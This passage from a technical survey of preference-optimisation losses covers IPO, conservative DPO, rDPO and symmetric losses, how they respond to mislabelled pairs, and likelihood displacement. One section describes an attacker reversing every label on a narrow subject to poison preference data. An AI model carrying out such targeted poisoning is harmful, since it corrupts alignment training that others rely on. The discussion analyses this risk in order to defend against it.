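This is surprising, because a label for one pair is not an unbiased estimate of the difference between two average win rates. The replacement works only when averaged over all pairs. The gap splits into one term per answer, $h(y,y')=a(y)-a(y')$, where $a$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. After expanding the squares, the only terms that involve both the policy and the preferences are products of $h$ with the label or with the win-rate difference. Both products have the same average, $\mathbb{E}\big[(2p^*(y\succ\mu)-1)\,a(y)\big]$, if the two answers are drawn independently from $\mu$. The two losses therefore differ by a constant, and the same policy minimizes both.

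Each labelled pair then counts twice: in the order $(y_w,y_l)$ with a label of 1, and in the reverse order with a label of 0. Reversing the order only changes the sign of $h$, so the average of the two terms is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Big(h-\frac1\tau\Big)^2+h^2\Big]=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

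IPO pushes the log-ratio gap of every pair towards $1/(2\tau)$ and pulls it back if it goes further. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5. The worked pair in the previous section had a gap of exactly 5, so IPO would leave that gap unchanged, while DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would still give the pair a weight of 0.378 and widen the gap.

In the 80% example, if there are many labels, four-fifths of them pull the gap towards +5 and the rest towards −5, so it settles at 3. If there is only one label, the gap goes to +5 or −5, depending on whether the label favours A or B. A small sample can still move the gap too far under IPO, but the error is finite and $\tau$ controls its size.

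### Tests with two, three and four answers

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on bandit problems, where the task is to choose among a few fixed answers, with no prompt and no language model. In the simplest problem, there are two answers, the reference model is uniform, and one answer is always preferred. DPO's optimum gives the preferred answer a probability of 100% for every $\tau$. IPO's gives it 99.3% when $\tau$ is 0.1, 62% when $\tau$ is 1 and 51% when $\tau$ is 10.

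They then trained policies over three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with one label per pair: *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *a* beats *c*. Each run lasted 18,000 steps, and they used ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing *a* at every value of $\tau$. IPO stayed near the reference model when $\tau$ was large. If the reference model is uniform, IPO's closed form gives *a* a probability of 96% at $\tau=0.1$ and 45% at $\tau=1$.

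Another test included an answer, c, that never wins. Such answers are common in real data, because an answer that appears only once has often lost its only comparison. According to the paper, DPO drove the probability of c to zero at every $\tau$, whereas IPO lowered it only gradually as regularisation weakened. However, the printed data set contains only two comparisons, a over b and b over a. Neither loss would then depend on c, so the description probably contains a misprint.

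The four-answer test is also puzzling. The fourth answer beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. At $\tau=0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the first answer's 99% win rate over the second. Yet at the minimum of DPO's loss, the model reproduces each answer's average win rate. DPO should therefore rank the answers in the same order as IPO, with the fourth averaging 69% and the first 50% if all pairs are equally common. A finite sample of labels or incomplete training might explain the reported result.

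These experiments show that $\tau$ keeps its effect when labels are unanimous, as the theory predicts. The paper calls them "sufficient to prove" that IPO learns better from sampled preferences, which is too strong a claim for problems with at most four answers. The paper leaves experiments on language models to future work.

### Optimal policies can avoid the training answers

Fisch and colleagues extend the argument from one pair to a whole data set. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that each answer has its own free parameter. They state in Proposition 1 that every pair then has an infinite log-ratio gap at every global minimum of DPO's loss, for any beta above zero.

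Corollary 1 describes those minima when the reference model gives every answer a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The total probability of all the rejected answers must go to zero, and each preferred answer must keep some probability above zero, however small. The rest can go to answers that are not in the data.

Suppose the reference model gives each answer in a pair a probability of 10%, and beta is 0.1. One policy gives the preferred answer a probability of nearly 100% and the rejected one about $2\times10^{-22}$. A second policy gives them 0.1% and $2\times10^{-25}$, and puts the remaining 99.9% on answers that nobody has judged. Both policies have a margin of 5 and a DPO loss of 0.007, although only the first has learned to give the preferred answer.

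Beta can slow the approach to such a solution but, as Fisch and colleagues write, it "cannot alter the final destination". They argue that the assumptions are closer to practice than they look, since a pair typically has only one or a few labels and the policy may have billions of parameters. The assumption that each answer has its own parameter is less realistic, because in a language model, making one answer more likely also affects similar answers. This may either prevent the problem or make it worse. The result shows that some optima are bad policies, but not that training will find them. Researchers did, however, observe preferred answers losing probability during DPO training in 2024.

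IPO does not fully solve this problem either, because its loss also depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Azar and colleagues give an example in their appendix with a uniform reference model over three answers and data that cover only the first two. With $\tau=0.1$ and a certain preference, every policy with a ratio of about 148 to 1 between those two minimises the loss. A policy that splits its probability 99.3%, 0.7% and 0% meets this target, and so does one that splits it 14.8%, 0.1% and 85.1%. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the data cover every answer the reference model can produce, which a finite data set of long texts cannot come close to doing.

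### The implied comparison

Another objection to IPO is that its fixed target can shrink the score gap between two answers when consistent data is added. Suppose answer 2 is labeled better than answer 1, and answer 3 better than answer 2. Together, these labels imply that 3 is better than 1. Adding that comparison to the data should, if anything, increase confidence that 3 is better than 1, but Fisch and colleagues show that under IPO it brings the scores of 1 and 3 closer together.

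Let $T$ be the target gap. With only the two neighbouring pairs, IPO can give each a gap of exactly $T$, so answers 1 and 3 end up $2T$ apart. The added pair also has a target of $T$, so it pulls them closer together. The sum of the three squared errors is smallest when each neighbouring gap is $2T/3$ and the total gap is $4T/3$. Fisch and colleagues set the target at $1/\tau$, so the total gap falls from $2/\tau$ to $1.33/\tau$. With the original target of $1/(2\tau)$, it falls from $1/\tau$ to $0.67/\tau$.

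Their Proposition 7 shows that, for a chain of $n$ answers, adding all the implied comparisons reduces the distance between best and worst from $(n-1)T$ to $2(n-1)T/n$. With ten answers, the distance falls from $9T$ to $1.8T$. They also ran the three-answer case numerically with a version of DPO that has a forward KL penalty, and the added comparison made almost no difference.

In IPO's closed form, the learned gap reflects how often each answer beats the answers in the sample, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) explains. With all three pairs present and each answer equally common, answer 3 has an average win rate of 5/6, counting a tie with itself, and answer 1 has 1/6. The difference is 2/3, so the correct gap is $0.67/\tau$, the value that looked like unwanted shrinkage. The distortion comes from the smaller data set, which omits the pair of 1 and 3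 and so breaks the assumption that the two answers are independent draws.

This argument supports the objective more than the method. Labellers rarely see every pair, and the pairs in a data set are often chosen by a rule. Zephyr's data set, for example, always included the highest-scoring answer. The size of the differences that IPO learns therefore depends partly on which comparisons were collected.

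### Simplicity and later results

IPO meets the five conditions for simplicity as fully as DPO does. Its only setting, $\tau$, replaces DPO's beta. Both losses use the same log probabilities from the policy and the reference model, so training takes practically the same compute, and switching between them takes about one line of code.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same target margin of 1/2 for every pair, which pushes too hard on near ties and too weakly on clear preferences. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 148, whether that answer was slightly better or far better, and whether or not the reference model already favoured it.

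*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves this last point for both DPO and IPO. Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions, any loss in this family that improves the policy where the reference model is poor must make it worse where the reference model is ideal, because the loss pushes the policy away from the reference model everywhere. The paper also supports IPO's main claim. With one label per pair, IPO's optimum still moves between the reference model and a single best answer as $\tau$ changes, whereas DPO's optimum does not depend on the reference model.

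IPO's squared loss is also more sensitive to a wrong label than its bounded target might suggest. Suppose $\tau$ and beta are both 0.1 and the policy has learned a correct gap of 5 from similar pairs. If a new pair has its label reversed, its gradient on IPO's gap is twice as large as it would have been at the start of training. In DPO, the weight of that pair rises only from 0.50 to 0.62, and it can never exceed 1. But bounded preferences make IPO easier to analyse. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) studies a version of the loss that adjusts preferences for risk. If those preferences are bounded and some further conditions hold, a small change in the policy can change the loss only by a limited amount, which helps to bound how training carries over to new data.

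Evidence from language models is less favourable to IPO than the theory. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with several methods and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. The SFT model won 6.3% of comparisons, IPO 11.2% and DPO 14.6%. Corrected for answer length, the figures were 4.0%, 13.3% and 16.7%. These results come from a single benchmark and a team promoting a rival method, and a different value of $\tau$ might change the order. But Fisch and colleagues tuned $\tau$ over seven values on preference data with an artificial length bias, and also found that IPO did worse than distilling a reward model's scores.

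## November 2023 onwards: correcting for mislabelled pairs

IPO limits how far a single label can move the policy, but a wrong label still moves it in the wrong direction. From November 2023, several methods adjusted the loss to correct for this. Most assume a *flip rate* $\varepsilon$, the share of pairs whose preference label is reversed.

### How common wrong labels are

Published estimates usually say that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compiles figures from earlier work. Crowd workers gave the wrong label 19–37% of the time on questions from MT-Bench. AI judges were wrong 15% to about 41% of the time, depending on the data set, and reward models were wrong 21–37% of the time. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025)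 cites estimates above 25% for Anthropic's helpful-harmless conversations, which many DPO experiments use.

Many of these figures measure disagreement with another set of human labels, which also contains errors. They can also include ordinary differences of opinion, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for. The flip rate in the methods below covers only label reversals beyond those differences, so it should usually be lower than the published range.

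### What wrong labels do to DPO

Gao and colleagues measured the damage by controlling the error rate. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers that a 770-million-parameter policy had written when summarizing Reddit posts and responding in Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. They then corrupted some of the labels, trained the policy with DPO, and used the same reward model to count how often the policy's answers beat the SFT model's.

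Their abstract says that 10 percentage points more noise can cut the win rate by 30 points. In the detailed results, this happens only when more than 40% of the labels are wrong. Below 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats the claim without this condition, which makes training on typical data sets sound more fragile than the experiment suggests. Even with 45% of labels wrong, DPO policies beat the SFT model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, they lost more often than they won.

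A theorem from Liang and colleagues suggests why the damage accelerates. If labels are plentiful and a share $\varepsilon$ of them is reversed at random, DPO's optimum turns a true preference probability $p$ into

$$p+\varepsilon(1-2p)$$

If the better answer is truly preferred 80% of the time, randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowers its observed share to 74%, and flipping 40% lowers it to 56%. The better answer stays ahead until the flip rate reaches 50%, but with a lead of only 56 to 44, it can easily end up behind in a finite sample.

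Gao and colleagues also tested errors that fall mostly on close pairs and errors from an inaccurate reward model. At the same error rate, these did about as much harm as random flips. Raising beta, the standard protection against a faulty reward, did not help and sometimes hurt. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the results significantly worse.

### Conservative DPO

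In November 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of the DPO paper, proposed a simple change in a short note. His method, conservative DPO, borrows label smoothing from ordinary classification, where training treats a label as, say, 90% certain instead of 100%. Let $m$ be the margin of a pair and $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ its DPO loss. Conservative DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+\varepsilon m$$

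The second form follows because $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$. The example pair from the DPO section had a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. With a flip rate of 0.1, its conservative loss is 0.474 + 0.05 = 0.524.

The extra term reduces the pair's weight in the gradient from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. This reaches zero at

$$m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which is log 9, or 2.20, for a flip rate of 0.1. Conservative DPO stops widening the margin there, and pulls it back if it goes further. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 2.20 is a log-ratio gap of 22. Like IPO, the method therefore has a finite target for every pair. Unlike IPO, it limits the pull of a wrong label, since the weight can never exceed $1-\varepsilon$.

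However, conservative DPO does not undo the effect of wrong labels. Its loss for a label equals the average DPO loss from reversing that label 10% of the time. Since 10% of the labels in the data are already reversed, the method in effect trains on labels with 18% reversed. In the earlier example, where 80% of people prefer A to B, the right margin is 1.39. Given plentiful labels with 10% reversed, DPO would learn a margin of 1.05, and conservative DPO only 0.81.

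### rDPO and its proof

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed label's loss instead of adding it. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, adapts a 2013 technique for classification with noisy labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The loss is *unbiased*, which means that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. To see why, take a pair whose margin is $m$ when the label is right. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right and the loss is the expression above. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is reversed, and $m$ and $-m$ swap places. The average is

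$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel. The terms in $\ell(m)$ have the coefficient $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$, which equals $1-2\varepsilon$, so the average is $\ell(m)$.

For the worked pair, rDPO's loss is (0.9 × 0.474 − 0.1 × 0.974) / 0.8 = 0.412 if the label is right, and 1.037 if it is reversed. The average is 0.9 × 0.412 + 0.1 × 1.037 = 0.474, the clean DPO loss.

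| Worked pair, flip rate 0.1 | DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the right label | 0.474 | 0.524 | 0.412 |
| Loss with the label reversed | 0.974 | 0.924 | 1.037 |
| Average loss | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.474 |
| Weight with the right label | 0.378 | 0.278 | 0.503 |
| Weight with the label reversed | 0.622 | 0.522 | 0.747 |
| Average push towards the better answer | 0.278 | 0.198 | 0.378 |

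In the last row, the weight of a reversed label counts as negative. rDPO restores the push that DPO would have had with clean labels, 0.378, by giving every label more weight, including the wrong ones. It relies on the correct labels outnumbering the wrong ones.

Both methods are almost as simple as DPO. They use the same log probabilities, change about one line of code, and add one setting, the flip rate.

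### Why rDPO can still overfit

Unbiasedness concerns the average over many labels, but a data set usually has one label per pair. For a single pair, rDPO's loss can be written as

$$\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

As the margin grows, the first term approaches zero and the second falls without limit. With a flip rate of 0.1, the loss is −0.17 at a margin of 2.20, −1.25 at 10 and −12.5 at 100. DPO's weight shrinks towards zero for pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled, but rDPO's never falls below 0.125 at this flip rate, so rDPO can worsen the overconfidence that Azar and colleagues identified in DPO.

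At a flip rate of 0.1, rDPO counts each label as 112.5% of a vote for the preferred answer and −12.5% of a vote for the rejected one. At 0.4, these become 300% and −200%. The corrections cancel out only across enough similar pairs, and they make the loss noisier. For the worked pair, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.19 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 1.22 at 0.4, and it grows in proportion to the margin.

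Setting the flip rate too high also causes overconfidence. Suppose the true preference for A is 80% and the true flip rate is 0.1, so 74% of the labels favour A. With the flip rate set to 0.2, rDPO estimates a preference of 90% and a margin of 2.20, regardless of the number of labels. This is a reason not to use a published disagreement rate as the flip rate.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also describe a third loss but do not test it. If a label is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of observing it is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$, and training could minimise the negative logarithm of that chance. They object that this loss is biased, meaning that its average differs from the clean DPO loss, but with plentiful labels its minimum is still at the right margin. On a single pair, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it levels off at 0.105 instead of falling forever.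 It seems a better candidate than the paper suggests.

### The error bound

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in rDPO's estimated parameters is, with high probability, of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of trainable parameters. A similar bound holds for the reward that the policy loses compared with the optimal policy, multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the possible answers. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives a bound for DPO on clean data, which they describe as the first of its kind.

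To reach a given accuracy, rDPO therefore needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1, 6 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. The steep rise above 0.4 fits the pattern Gao and colleagues found for plain DPO.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each label is reversed independently with the same probability, which the learner knows.
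- The policy is *log-linear*: the log probability of an answer is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of fixed features. This is like training only the last layer of a language model.
- The reference model's answers vary along every direction of the feature space. If they all had the same value of some feature, the labels could not reveal whether people like it.

When the policy is a full neural network, the general theorem has an extra term that does not shrink with more data. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 160,000 pairs, $\sqrt{d/n}$ would also be about 200, so the bound is not useful for training every parameter. The full bound also includes a factor of roughly $e^{\beta}/\beta$, which grows when beta is very small or very large.

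### Tests of rDPO

The first experiment repeated the film-review task from the DPO paper. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues selected 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in reward and reversed 40% of the labels before training. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. Plain DPO with the reversed labels scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

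Conservative DPO thus did worse than no correction. But the same label smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87 when applied to training a separate reward model, followed by PPO. The rDPO correction raised it to 0.94.

They added no errors to Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and tried flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The best was 0.1, well below the estimates of 25% or more for this data set. They measured how much each method improved on the SFT model's win rate against the preferred answers in the data. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. With GPT-2-large and a Llama 2 judge, it was 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, in the same order. They tuned the flip rate for rDPO and reused it for conservative DPO, which may have put conservative DPO at a disadvantage.

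A later comparison by a different team found no such advantage. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 20,000 pairs from each of two data sets. They reversed up to 40% of the labels and gave rDPO the exact reversal rate. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with reference answers. The last row of the table shows their own method, which uses a *sigmoid loss*.

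| Win rate (%) | Helpful-harmless, none reversed | Helpful-harmless, 40% reversed | UltraFeedback, none reversed | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

One possible reason for rDPO's poor result is that the data sets already contained errors. If a quarter of the labels were wrong to begin with, reversing 40% of them at random would bring the total to 45%, so the "exact" rate of 40% would have been too low. Another possible reason is that training lasted only one epoch, which gave wrong labels less time to do harm.

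### Symmetric losses

The sigmoid loss belongs to a family of *symmetric* losses, in which the loss of a label and the loss of its reverse always add up to the same constant $K$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{sym}}(m)+\ell_{\mathrm{sym}}(-m)=K$$

The sigmoid loss is $\sigma(-m)$, for which $K$ is 1. Nishimori and colleagues put such a loss in place of DPO's and call the method Symmetric Preference Optimization, or SymPO. With random flips, the average loss of a pair becomes

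$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\mathrm{sym}}(m)+\varepsilon\big(K-\ell_{\mathrm{sym}}(m)\big)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\mathrm{sym}}(m)+\varepsilon K$$

At flip rates below 50%, this shrinks the clean loss by a fixed factor and adds a constant. Policies therefore rank the same by average loss on noisy labels as on clean ones, so the same policy is best on both, and finding it doesn't require knowing the flip rate.

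They then prove that the minimum of a symmetric loss ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. The proof assumes that the data include every possible pair, that there are enough labels to average out chance, and that most people prefer the answer with the higher reward. A policy whose implicit rewards have the right order earns more true reward on average than the reference model, because it shifts probability from worse answers to better ones.

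The ranking theorem covers DPO's loss as well as symmetric losses, so it does not by itself favour symmetric ones. Flipping labels at random with a probability below 50% does not change which response the majority prefers, so with unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit every pair, DPO would also find the right order. Symmetric losses have an advantage when the policy cannot fit every pair, because they still rank the available policies correctly, whereas DPO's loss may not.

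The sigmoid loss and DPO also weight wrong labels differently during training. Under the sigmoid loss, a pair's weight is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is the same whether the label is right or reversed. When the policy favours the better response by a margin of 3, that weight is 0.045, while DPO gives the right label 0.047 and the reversed one 0.953. However, the sigmoid loss also gives a correct label little weight when the policy strongly favours the worse response, so such mistakes are slow to correct.

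Symmetric losses don't capture how strong a preference is. Even with plentiful labels, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether 60% or 99% of people prefer the answer. So SymPO is robust to randomly flipped labels but does not prevent the extreme margins that IPO was designed to avoid.

The method's clearest gains came from a small test with pairs of handwritten digits, where a higher digit had a higher reward. With 40% of labels reversed, a reward model trained for 100 epochs picked the higher digit 58% of the time with DPO's logistic loss, 69% with the sigmoid loss, and 71% with the ramp loss, which is also symmetric. With clean labels, accuracy was between 90% and 92% for all three. A third symmetric loss reached only 78% on clean labels, so a symmetric loss does not always train well.

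In the language-model tests, the sigmoid loss beat DPO even when no labels had been reversed. This could be because the original labels contain errors or because the loss suits these data sets for another reason. The significance tests covered ten rounds of generating answers, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The published version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops "Robust" from the title and claims only "competitive or higher performance than existing robust methods" when noise is high.

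### Stopping after finitely many steps

The results so far describe the minimum of a loss, which real training seldom reaches. Im and Li study training that stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, none of which corrects for wrong labels.

At the start of training, correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs have equal weight. If 10% of the labels are wrong, they cancel the effect of another 10%, leaving 80% of the total weight to move the model in the right direction. The wrong labels gain their extra weight only later in training.

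Im and Li prove their result for a simplified task with answers of one token. The prompts fall into two groups with opposite preferences. The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and each group clusters around its own direction. A number $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly is at most

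$$c\,\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big)$$

for some constant $c$. This holds for every flip rate up to a limit just below 50%, and the limit approaches 50% as the number of pairs grows. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is 0.47 when $\gamma$ is 1/8, 0.06 when it is 1/4 and about $10^{-15}$ when it is 1. Tight clusters can therefore make even a high flip rate almost harmless.

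With looser clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The same expression appears in the analysis of rDPO, although the loss here contains no correction. The two theorems measure different things, since Im and Li consider only whether the policy ranks a pair correctly. But they suggest that noisier labels require more pairs even with rDPO's correction.

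Im and Li tested the prediction by training all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements about an AI's behaviour, with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. One set of statements concerned willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between agents that cannot communicate), and another concerned the desire to remove safety precautions. The model's representations of the two sides were much further apart for the first set (18.3 against 5.1), and accuracy on that set held up under a larger share of reversed labels. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two sides better in both sets and was more robust on both.

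They suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware method only if the separation is small. The check is easy to do, but the evidence for it comes from very short answers. A policy can also rank responses accurately without writing good text.

### Errors that are not random

All these guarantees assume that the errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. Nishimori and colleagues note that people mislabel similar answers more often than clearly different ones, a case their analysis does not cover. They do allow the flip rate to depend on whether the first or the second answer in the pair is better. They argue that randomly swapping the order of the answers turns the two rates into a single average rate.

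Their own example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains an answer from GPT-4 and one from an older model, GPT-4's answer is better in 80 of them, and a biased annotator wrongly picks GPT-4 in 8 of the other 20. A policy that ranks every pair correctly agrees with 92 of the labels, and one that just prefers GPT-4's style agrees with 88. If the same number of errors had fallen at random, the second policy would have agreed with only about 75. Swapping the order does not change this, because the style still shows which model wrote each answer. The equivalence holds when the original order is unrelated to the answers, but here they are related. If the annotator always picks GPT-4, the policy that has learned only GPT-4's style agrees with all 100 labels, while the correct policy agrees with 80.

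Deliberate mislabelling can be even harder to correct, because an attacker can choose which pairs to reverse. If someone reverses every label on a subject that makes up 1% of the data, the overall flip rate is 1%, but the rate on that subject is 100%. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, rDPO would weight these labels slightly more than DPO does, and would learn the reversed preference slightly faster. Conservative DPO would limit the margin to 4.6 but would still learn the reversed preference.

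Im and Li briefly consider an adversary who can corrupt a limited number of pairs, such as 100 in 10,000. They expect the risk to be higher than in their theorem, because the adversary could put the errors where they do the most harm, but they do not prove a bound. Methods that assess each pair separately might catch some of these errors, and Dr. DPO, a later method, trains against the worst plausible version of the data. But if every label on a subject is reversed, no method can detect the mistake from the labels alone.

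## 2024: preferred answers lose probability, and penalties that prevent it

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when every label is right, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives both answers a log probability of −50, and during training the preferred answer falls to −60 and the rejected one to −75. The log-ratio gap is then −10 − (−25) = 15. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 1.5 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.201, even though the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before.

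The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and list six earlier papers in which both probabilities fell during training. The corollary about DPO's optimal policies showed that such policies exist. In 2024, researchers studied whether training finds them and, if so, what to add to the loss to prevent this.

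### The bag-of-words case

Fisch and colleagues study a toy model that ignores word order. It draws each of an answer's $n$ tokens independently from the same distribution, in which token $i$ has probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. A DPO step on one pair adds a positive multiple of $\Delta$ to the parameters, where $\Delta$ is the count of each token in the preferred answer minus its count in the rejected one.

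If the vocabulary has five words and "the food was good" is preferred to "the food was bad", the shared words cancel, so $\Delta$ is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for the rest. Training raises the probability of "good" and lowers that of "bad". Since probabilities sum to 1, the shared words lose probability as "good" gains it.

| Answer | Probability at the start | After $\theta$ reaches +3 for "good" and −3 for "bad" |
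|---|---|---|
| the food was good | 0.16% | 0.007% |
| the food was bad | 0.16% | 0.00002% |
| good good good good | 0.16% | 57% |

The preferred answer is now about 400 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but the model mostly writes "good good good good". Fisch and colleagues prove that probability shifts this way, from the preferred answer towards a string that repeats the token with the largest count difference.

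They also prove that an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability falls at every step. The bound starts at 100%, so the probability itself can still rise. In the example, it rises from 0.16% to about 0.22% before declining. Stopping early would help here, but they point out that it would leave the model undertrained on pairs whose answers differ more. If the two answers share no words, the preferred one becomes more likely.

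Real language models condition each token on the ones before it, so they can learn to write "good" only after "the food was". The toy model still suggests why similar answers are risky.

### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues found the same problem in a very simple setting. In each prompt, the model was given a statement and asked to say in one token whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

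| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a leading space), Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes (with a leading space) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

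The third row shows the largest fall, but it is harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. Razin and colleagues call such displacement *benign*, and call it *catastrophic* when the probability goes to something much worse, as when a model trained to say "No" instead of "Never" starts to say "Yes". They saw similar results without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO. Earlier papers had attributed the fall to SFT, limited model capacity or training on many examples. It can happen without any of these, although more examples can make it worse.

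Their explanation is geometric. The model turns the prompt into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and holds a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, so the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point the same way:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\big\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big\rangle+c$$

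where $c$ is the same for every token $z$ other than the two in the pair.

A constructed two-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain the most. Let the first coordinate measure how negative a word is, and give "No" the vector (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), and its inner product is −1 with "No", −3 with "Never" and +3 with "Yes". Moving in this direction widens the gap between "No" and "Never", but "Yes" gains more than either because "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from it also means moving towards positive words.

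Razin and colleagues prove that, in the one-token case, the preferred token never loses probability if training changes only the token vectors and leaves $h$ fixed. In the bag-of-words model, the preferred answer instead loses probability because several positions in the answer share one distribution.

For longer answers the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES score:

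$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each answer. A higher score predicts a larger fall. Computing it takes one pass over the data before training.

They tested the score on UltraFeedback by training three models on subsets of 512 pairs, centred on five different percentiles of the score. The higher the percentile, the more log probability the preferred answers lost, without exception. On the subsets with the lowest scores, the preferred answers gained log probability. The edit distance between the two answers, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, predicted these changes poorly. Pairs with a long rejected answer tend to have high CHES scores, so they filtered data with a version of the score that divides by length.

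### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

The most worrying result comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused many. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

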